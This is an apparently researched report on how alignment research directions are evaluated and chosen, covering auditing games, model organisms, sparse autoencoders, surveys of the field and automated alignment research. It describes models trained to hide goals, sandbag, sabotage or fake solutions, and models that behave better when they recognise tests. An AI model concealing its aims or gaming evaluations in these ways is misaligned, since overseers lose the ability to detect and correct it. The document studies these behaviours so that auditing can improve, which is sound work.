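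Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending one particular metric he had thought about carefully, and asked Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

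A bad metric does the most damage when it replaces better judgement. Suppose researchers' judgement has a predictive validity of 0.2, and they abandon it for a metric with a validity of 0.1. In the model where they back the top scorer, this halves the expected value of their choice. Using the metric alongside their judgement is less dangerous. Ngo's objection therefore applies more strongly to a funder who ranks the whole field by auditing scores than to one who uses the scores to choose between auditing tools.

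Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, broadly supported Marks but feared that the test models would be too different from the systems that worry him most. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so questioning them in many ways works very well, but he does not expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. He also noted that a tool might help an AI agent by making up for a weakness that human auditors do not have. Marks confirmed that good test models had been difficult to build. He had no evidence that they resembled the dangerous systems, and nobody could have had such evidence in 2025.

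Fabien Roger considered the test models the hardest and most valuable part of the work. He expected most methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% mattered less to him than finding a tool that obviously helped. He thought the researchers in the original game had not needed an agent to learn which methods worked. Marks agreed about the test models but replied that a measure of progress has to be repeatable, and that agents make the game repeatable. He also took intermediate success rates more seriously than Roger did.

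### AuditBench and other games

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) soon added 56 test models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for instance, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. They report that before the concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger concealment method reduced both figures to 2% or less.

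An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method for making the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
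| Chat, plus assisted writing of the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus assisted sampling of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus assisted completion of ordinary text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model helped by writing many different prompts. Without this help, the same three methods gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. This makes it hard to rank research directions by such scores, because a good idea can look useless until someone turns it into a convenient tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often used a tool too little, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Some tools also distracted them. The honesty method, for example, made models admit to faults they did not have.

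The rankings also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nine of the twelve additional tools made the agent worse on this harder group, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so choosing a tool for its results on the easier models would have gained almost nothing on the harder ones. Nobody knows which group better resembles future systems, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

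The results partly support Roger. The agent detected one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. Other cases were less clear-cut. For example, the agent detected that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and 41 with Petri. The large number of runs can also make the averages look more precise than they are, because each tool's 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. A new set of behaviours could change how the tools rank.

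AuditBench also does not penalise wrong guesses. Every model in it has a planted flaw, whereas a company has to decide whether a model has a serious flaw at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could do this with five models, two of which concealed their abilities during tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. When the rules allowed them more methods, they got two right, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

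Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. The two games also used different models and different flaws, so comparing them does not show exactly how much concealment matters.

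False alarms are a bigger problem when serious flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw, and auditors detect it 58% of the time but also report one in 30% of the models without it. Only about 9% of their alarms would be correct. A research direction that reduced false alarms might be more useful to a company than one that found more planted flaws, but a test that ignores false alarms would not measure that benefit.

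### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Training a model to have a flaw can also damage it in other ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained, using up to seven methods, to have harmless quirks such as odd beliefs about baking cakes. Two models showed the cake quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one repeated itself endlessly while the other answered normally.

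*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined whether such damage affects the tools under test. It compared general knowledge across 19 models from this set with the success of the logit lens, which translates a model's activity partway through its calculation into likely next words. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their original knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% range is wide, roughly 0.47 to 0.90, because there were so few models.

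Wang and colleagues then retrained 80 models from another collection, each of which follows a hidden rule when making a decision such as whether to buy a car. The new training method kept the rules but did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. This is better evidence than the first correlation, because each model was compared with its own original version.

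Damage made this tool look worse than it was, but other side effects of training can make tools look better than they are. Training on documents can leave traces of their subject throughout a model's internal activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. A tool that reads this activity may then easily find a planted flaw but miss one that arose during ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers check a model organism's knowledge, conversation and internal activity as well as its planted behaviour. Most of the earlier projects they reviewed had checked only some of these.

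In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in models' responses to real users instead of planting flaws. Marks, who supervised the work, had warned a year earlier about tools that work only on model organisms. When the researchers found strange behaviour, they changed the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, a model wrongly claimed that a piece of code could produce only numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The variable names "max" and "min" had misled it. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

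The researchers had thousands of questions with known answers. They showed an AI agent a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. The result was the same for both models under investigation and for agents from three companies. Another AI system spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools and found none.

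Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they add ideas unrelated to the conversation to a model's internal activity, so an auditor can look for what does not belong. In the code example, by contrast, the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the hard part was working out that they had caused the mistake. The tools often identified both a cause and its effect, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where changing the prompt altered the behaviour.

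Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They found that in every case a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that the tools are useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers can then test in other ways.

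The study is a limited test of these tools. The agents could read the model's internal activity but not change it, since changing it would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Researchers could answer all the questions by editing a prompt, whereas interpretability would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible. And because all three tools scored about zero, the study cannot show whether auditing games rank tools correctly. It does show that a tool can help a lot with planted flaws without helping with natural ones.

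### How sparse autoencoders lost favour

Tests on practical tasks have already changed how researchers regard one research direction, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, so one might stand for French poetry and another for computer errors. Many interpretability researchers worked on the method in 2023 and 2024. They often judged it by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity and how easy they were to understand, but neither measure shows that the features are useful.

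In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. They trained classifiers to detect particular concepts in a model's internal activity under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. Sparse autoencoders also looked promising for several other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, until the researchers achieved similar results without them.

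In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results on sparse autoencoders. Its main practical task was detecting users' harmful requests, and a simple classifier working directly on the model's activity did better than one that used sparse autoencoders. The team announced that it would give research on the method a lower priority. It had compared a popular direction with a simpler alternative on a useful task and then moved its effort elsewhere, much as the argument about research directions recommends. It did this without waiting for superhuman systems, which counts against any claim that alignment researchers have no means of choosing between directions.

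The auditing game of the same month was more favourable to sparse autoencoders, which helped one of the winning teams find the hidden aim. The two results can both be right, because researchers detecting harmful requests have already defined what they are looking for, while an auditor does not know what to look for. But that team's autoencoder had also been trained on the invented documents. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard one on their copy of the model, they found a feature that was active when the model exploited its reward model's mistakes. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and they did not test whether it would have led an auditor to the flaw.

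Later evidence on sparse autoencoders has mostly been discouraging. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that they gave little benefit on any type of model. They raised detection of the scepticism about AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but other tools raised it more. They were also one of the three tools that failed to help Karvonen and colleagues with natural behaviour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method beats random baselines, and cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

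Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025, Google published a technical report on Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of interpretability tools that includes them. Continuing this work seems reasonable, since all these tests used particular versions of the method, and a better version might do well. But the evidence, which comes from several kinds of test with different weaknesses, justifies moving some people to other work. Researchers relying only on the original auditing game might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

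### When a safety score measures general ability

A safety benchmark can also mislead researchers by measuring how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined the results of standard ability tests into one capability score for each of dozens of models, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. A model that knows more will usually do better on these questions, even if nobody has made it more honest.

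The more strongly a benchmark correlates with general capability, the less it can correlate with an aspect of safety that is unrelated to capability. If its correlation with capability is 0.9, its correlation with that aspect cannot exceed √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Researchers who picked directions by such a benchmark would often reward work that makes models more capable without making them safer.

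Comparing models of similar capability reduces the problem. Marks's proposal avoids part of it, because researchers keep the flawed model and the agent the same and change only the tools. But a tool's benefit may still depend on how capable the agent is. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and they expect more capable agents may need less help to use tools well. A ranking of tools may therefore go out of date even if the test models stay the same.

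Wang and colleagues found a related problem in model organisms. If one research group tests its tool on a healthy model and another tests its tool on a damaged one, the first tool may score higher only because the healthy model is more capable.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues report that earlier studies found leading models can detect features of an evaluation and behave differently during it. A model could do this without a secret plan, for example because it learned in training that test-like questions call for especially careful answers.

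If models can recognise when they are being tested, the less effective of two alignment methods can get the better test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in 5% of tests. One method halves the real rate, which lowers the test rate to 2.5%. Another leaves the real rate at 10% but makes the model recognise 90% of its tests, which lowers the test rate to 1%. Researchers who relied on the tests would choose the second method, even though it did not reduce real misbehaviour.

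More tests like these would not correct this mistake, because the model would recognise them too. Researchers can make tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for recognition that the models had not put into words. But nobody knew the right answer in these cases, so it was hard to tell how far to trust the tools. Researchers usually check whether a tool is reliable by trying it on a model organism, which is a model with a planted flaw, but a tool that works on planted flaws may not work on natural ones.

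Researchers can at least plant test recognition in a model too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Hua and colleagues that used such a model and tried to make it act as it would with real users by altering its internal activity. If such a method worked on models that had learned to recognise tests in several different ways, researchers would have more reason to trust it on a model whose behaviour outside tests they had not yet seen.

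## How alignment directions win people and money

Test results led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind to move away from sparse autoencoders. Finding out whether alignment researchers usually choose between directions based on test results would require knowing how many directions there are, who works on them, and why people join or leave.

### The size of the field

The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that have worked on technical AI safety, a category somewhat broader than alignment. In 2025, 67 of them were still active, and together they had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. The author's estimate for 2022 was about 300.

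Readers objected that the total was too low. One of them, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated that it has about 18 technical researchers, but the list includes 10. He added that the list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that.

Arb Research describes about 70 directions in its yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), after roughly two hours' work on each. It estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve. Most of these people train commercial models at AI companies. Their number nearly equals the forum post's total for the whole field, so any estimate of the field's size depends mainly on whether it includes them.

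Other directions have far fewer people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. In the forum post, organisations classed under interpretability have 122 staff, while active organisations classed under agent foundations have eight.

Published work is also unevenly spread across directions. Of the roughly 770 outputs in the 2025 review, about half are on interpretability or model evaluation, and about 8% are on theory. These counts are approximate, since some work may appear twice and a reader found three invented titles in one entry. Arb Research admits that it mostly finds "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write papers about, so a researcher who has spent a year thinking about a hard problem without publishing is probably missing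 from the review.

Much of the recent growth in AI safety research has come from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in it. In a count that used a language model to classify papers, AI safety made up 0.3% of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a specialist organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 checked for 2026. Conference reviewers, university supervisors and employers therefore have a growing influence on which directions survive, and even a safety funder who judged directions perfectly would control only part of the field.

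### A survey of research priorities

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, reports experts' ratings of 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited, mainly people who had written important papers in these areas, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

Each expert chose the areas they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and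 ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what abilities larger models will have | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Debate between AI systems | 10 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
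| Eliciting latent knowledge | 8 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

The experts were optimistic, and all but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. They tended to prefer practical work on evaluating and monitoring models over theory, though the second question favours work that can show results within two years.

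The exact ranking means little, because the areas averaged only about five raters each. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have fallen to sixth. The three highest and three lowest areas each had only three or four raters, while the five areas with 14 or more raters all ranked between 6th and 25th. Small samples would produce this pattern even if the areas were equally good, since averages of a few ratings are more often extreme. A funder who backed the top few areas based on this ranking would probably overestimate their value, an error known as the optimizer's curse.

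The experts may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly asked people to rate areas they knew, but someone who has spent five years on a direction probably thought it promising to begin with. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the scores.

#### How widely the experts disagreed

If people picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random, the variance would be about 2. For monitoring AI agents, the variance was 0.50 on importance and 0.44 on tractability, so the raters largely agreed. Twelve people rated building verifiable and robust AI architectures, and the variances were 2.63 and 2.97, so many of their answers were near opposite ends of the scale.

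Within interpretability, raters disagreed strongly about feature and circuit analysis, with variances of 2.95 and 2.17, but mostly agreed that interpretability methods were worth validating and applying. The samples are small, but this suggests that people who disagree about a direction may still agree on the need to test it.

Strong disagreement is normal in a healthy young field, because people start from different assumptions, few results have arrived, and it is useful for someone to pursue each possibility. One survey isn't enough to tell whether experts disagree for these reasons or because their field produces no evidence that could show who is right and change their minds.

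Repeating the survey might show whether the field is learning. If it is, ratings should change after important results, and people who started on opposite sides should move in the same direction. Agreement alone would not be enough, since fashion can produce it too. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had said beforehand which results would change their ratings. Sparse autoencoders would be a convenient test because the survey closed early in March 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind reported its negative results on them. If the same experts rated feature and circuit analysis again now, their answers would show whether those results had persuaded anyone outside the DeepMind team.

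### Wentworth's account of selection

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argued that alignment researchers are mostly choosing the wrong problems. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems, whether or not the solutions would help people survive advanced AI.

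His main explanation uses two imaginary newcomers with similar training, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob has clearly produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether it matters.

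A field can shift toward easier problems without anyone being foolish or dishonest. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people still work on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so about 85% of those remaining work on the easy problem. In simulations, laboratories adopted poor methods through a similar process.

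Recruiting twice as many people to each problem would leave that share at 85%, but it would put about 25 people on the hard problem instead of 12. If solving the hard problem depends on one unusually able or lucky person, the extra recruits are useful even though the field is just as lopsided.

#### How good the evidence is

Wentworth says that he is assuming the field focuses on easy problems and trying to explain why. He does not track researchers to see who stayed and who left. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones under his selection model. He offers a plausible mechanism, supported by his impressions of the people he has met.

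The survey fits his example only weakly. Experts rated eliciting latent knowledge slightly more important than debate but slightly less tractable, which left debate seven places higher in the ranking. Eight to ten experts rated each direction, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The spread of directions across problems also fits Wentworth's description. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 directions that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help keep a system willing to accept shutdown and correction. However, these counts are the reviewers' guesses, and the review favours work that produces papers, which would make the field look more like Wentworth's description than it is.

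A better test would be to follow people after they finish a training programme and record what problem each person chose, what they produced in six months and whether they got more funding. Independent judges would rate each problem's importance, though their ratings would still be opinions. If Wentworth is right, output should predict continued funding much better than the importance ratings do.

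#### Replies to Wentworth

Wentworth expects many researchers to say that progress on an easier problem is useful in itself, or that near-term AI systems will help solve the harder one. He regards these answers as rationalisations. He imagines a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, switches to something easier, and then finds a reason to justify the switch.

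People do behave like Carol, but the reasons she gives could still be correct. Leike and Carlsmith both defend using AI systems to help with alignment, and anyone who rejects that plan has to answer their arguments, whatever made it attractive. Debate also became easier to test as models improved, so Bob's early results may be worth more than they seem.

Alice's departure isn't necessarily a failure either. If ten capable people try a problem, all conclude that they don't see how to make progress on it, and write down what they tried, the field has learned something about the problem. The loss is greater if they leave no record, because the next person has to start from nothing.

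Wentworth also describes selection by AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly meets two safety researchers, one of whom thinks alignment is incompatible with racing ahead. The executive adopts the other researcher's views, in a version that suits the company even better. This example is also invented, but the incentive is real, and it would favour some directions whether or not they work.

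Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the present situation largely on student clubs that brought in undergraduates without enough technical background. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard problems quickly see ways to approach them. But those approaches may not solve the problems, and Bob also felt he was making progress. The new community would need some way to tell whether its members were right.

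### The case for more directions

Adam Shimi has made perhaps the most thoughtful case for variety in alignment research. In 2022 he wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, yet he wanted more people to work on many of them. He thought research seldom advances through one clearly correct idea. More often, people propose ideas that are partly right, and others correct them, combine them or keep only a small piece.

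Shimi's examples come from the history of science. Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the sun at first predicted their positions less accurately than the older theory did. Chemists worked out the formulas of simple molecules by combining several approaches, none of which was enough by itself. Shimi reviewed the main alignment directions of the time in the same spirit, giving a doubt about each and something useful it had contributed. For example, he doubted that AI developers would build brain-like AI before other kinds of advanced AI, but he valued one researcher's work on it because it brought results from neuroscience into alignment.

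Shimi also argued that different researchers notice different evidence. Each way of looking at a problem eventually yields less, so ten copies of the best researcher would be worth less than ten good researchers with different approaches. This is a stronger argument for variety than the fact that more directions give more chances to succeed. In the calculations with a 5% base rate, a failed direction contributes nothing, but Shimi expects most failed directions to contribute something.

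One reader agreed that the field should have a variety of approaches but worried that pursuing variety for its own sake could encourage people to abandon careful thinking too early. He pointed out that many great ideas looked bad at first, but so did many ideas that really were bad. He also said alignment differs from most scientific success stories because its researchers need to solve one particular problem. Historians can celebrate a strange idea that solved some important problem, even if its inventor was working on a different one.

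That objection limits what the historical examples can show. Later astronomers could find the valuable part of Copernicus's theory because they could compare it with observations of the planets. Alignment researchers choosing which pieces of a failed direction to keep would still need some way to judge them, though judging a small piece may be easier than judging the whole.

Shimi tried to put his view into practice in 2022 with Refine, a three-month programme at the AI company Conjecture for people developing new approaches to alignment. It ran for only one small group. Even very good reviews from its participants would be weak evidence that alignment needs more directions, because no decisive test of their ideas exists yet.

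#### Funders who cannot judge

A funder who has little idea which directions are good might reasonably spread money widely. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did something like this in 2025, when it invited proposals in 21 research areas with a budget of about $40 million. That averages about $1.9 million per area, enough to fund a small team for a few years but much less than the $10 million in the survey question.

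Having several funders may matter more than having one that supports more directions. In the count of conference papers, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder. Suppose a funder supports 40% of good directions and 15% of bad ones, and 5% of all directions are good. A second funder with the same ability but independent judgement would raise a good direction's chance of support from 40% to 64%. The share of supported directions that are good would fall slightly, from 12% to 11%. The second funder would need its own money, and the benefit would disappear if both relied on the same advisers.

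O'Brien and colleagues hoped their ranking would stop funders from simply backing the most visible laboratories and the most popular approaches. It could help, but if every funder followed it, they would all repeat its mistakes, and some of its positions depend on three people's answers.

### Why work on a direction stops

Whether alignment directions win or lose mostly by chance depends on why researchers abandon them. The field is learning if they usually leave because of test results, but a good direction can disappear as easily as a bad one if they leave because a manager resigned or a grant ran out.

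*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* marks three technical organisations as closed, all in 2024, but gives no reasons. The table adds two well-known cases in which a company stopped or reduced work on a direction.

| Work | What happened | Apparent main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), technical research | The institute turned mainly to advocacy in 2024 | Its leaders lost hope of succeeding in time |
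| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Closed in 2024 | Conflict with the university's administration |
| New York University's Alignment Research Group | Closed in 2024 | Not stated, though its leader went to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Broken up in 2024 | Its leaders left |
| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders | Lower priority from 2025 | Poor results on practical tasks |

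Of the five cases, only the sparse autoencoder work clearly lost support because of a published test. With so few cases, the true share of directions that lose support this way could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and the cases are not a random sample.

MIRI is the hardest to classify. Its leaders said in 2020 that research they had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Like Alice, they moved on when they found they were making no progress, and that may have been good judgement. But they had kept much of the research private, so other researchers could not check whether the idea had failed or only MIRI's attempt at it.

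Closing a team also doesn't necessarily end its research direction. OpenAI created the Superalignment team to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a reader questioned an entry implying that the work continued. The reader understood from press reports that the team was gone and that Jan Leike, one of its leaders, had complained that OpenAI was not providing the computing power it had promised. A contributor to the review replied that other researchers were still pursuing the direction. The 2025 edition still included weak-to-strong generalization, which the 2024 edition had listed with the team's work, and listed four outputs for it.

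A systematic record of abandoned directions would help to settle how much of this is chance. Arb Research keeps a list of inactive directions called the Graveyard. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, explains that the reviewers sort directions by whether they are active and have produced public work, and that they checked with most of the people involved in case they had missed something. The list is useful for finding directions that have stopped, but to separate evidence from chance, it would also need to include why each one stopped, what its supporters had expected to find, and where they went next.

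Comparing one year's list with the next does not reliably show what share of directions survive, because the reviewers split, merge and rename directions each year. They also searched harder for work in 2025, when the number of links rose from about 300 to 800, although they estimate that the field grows by only about 20% a year. A direction may therefore appear or vanish between lists without anyone starting or stopping work on it.

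The number of papers is not a reliable sign of confidence in a direction either. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and closely related methods, more than for any other interpretability direction, in the year that Google DeepMind reduced its work on them. Papers take months to finish, so many of these projects probably began before the negative results appeared. But researchers might also have continued because the method reliably produces papers, as Wentworth would predict. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each project started and whether its researchers had already seen the negative results.

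## What happened when AI made research ideas cheap

Nobody can rerun the history of alignment research with ten times as many ideas, but AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have recently made research ideas much cheaper in several fields. In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), agents thought of ideas, tested them and wrote them up for an average of $3.11 a paper. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every human working day. He warns that the figure is preliminary and that more work does not necessarily mean more progress.

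If difficulty choosing between research directions limits progress, making ideas easier to generate should help most where researchers can check them quickly and accurately. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, describes roughly this pattern. It finds automation more credible where researchers can run the work and quickly verify the results, and less credible where validation comes late. It also finds current systems good at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at rejecting poor directions.

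This comparison is only a rough test of the claim. Agents mostly produce candidates within an existing direction, such as a proof or a way of training a model, rather than new directions. Developers also train AI systems heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so the systems may have better ideas in fields with good checks.

### Mathematics and algorithms

Mathematicians have long looked for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. With three links and two steps, the largest network has ten points: a starting point, its three neighbours, and two more beyond each neighbour. For most larger combinations nobody knows the largest possible size, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found so far. Anyone can check a new entry exactly by having a computer count the links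 and steps.

DeBardeleben counted 192 replaced records in this table between 1 January and 7 October 2026. They covered 80 of the table's 126 combinations, so some combinations had their record replaced more than once. This burst of new records coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but the table's log is incomplete for earlier years, and the count does not show that AI caused the increase.

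AI's role is clearer in other cases. FunSearch, which combines a language model that writes programs with an automatic evaluator, made the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in a problem about sets of points. A later system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. As with computer-checked proofs, extra candidates use computing time but mislead almost nobody.

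In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. Even if each manuscript solved a different problem, the model would have solved only about 18% of the problems. This low success rate matters little when a computer can reject the failures. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but DeBardeleben does not say how many, and the others may contain errors. By contrast, he reports Lean proofs for all ten results in a set that OpenAI released in August.

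Mathematicians have to read the proofs that no computer has checked. If each manuscript took a week, one person would need about 14 years to read all 722. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of a commercial system's time per result, on average. Even when there is a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is interesting. Mathematicians therefore have plenty of candidate results, and the slow part has become checking them and absorbing them into the field.

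### Alignment failures with a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated alignment research. Their agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These were deception, power seeking, social bias, revealing private information, concealing uncertainty, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, making claims that a source did not support, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted.

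For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. It measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method had closed, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on every benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

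Scores rose for all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to decide which methods to test further, so the results from Petri, the automated testing program, are better evidence. The chosen methods reduced almost all of the failures in Petri's conversations.

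When agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to directly testing the claim, because ideas were as easy to generate as before and only the check on them was worse.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

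The agents' lead does not show that they had better ideas. People submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the lead is therefore luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above their true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not direct.

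Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose the idea themselves. The agents' own methods became slightly less varied over time while their scores kept rising. When the problem was a model giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach of training the model on better answers it had written itself.

With a good test, then, repeated attempts at a familiar direction were enough, and new directions added little. But Chen and colleagues had chosen failures that researchers had already studied widely, so a workable direction probably existed before the agents began. When Chen's team made agents try only unusual methods, the winning method did much better than the ordinary one in Petri's tests for power seeking, but worse in its tests for giving in to users.

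AI-generated ideas may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. DeBardeleben describes a system that generated scientific hypotheses for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped getting farther from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between concepts.

#### Cheating and other limits

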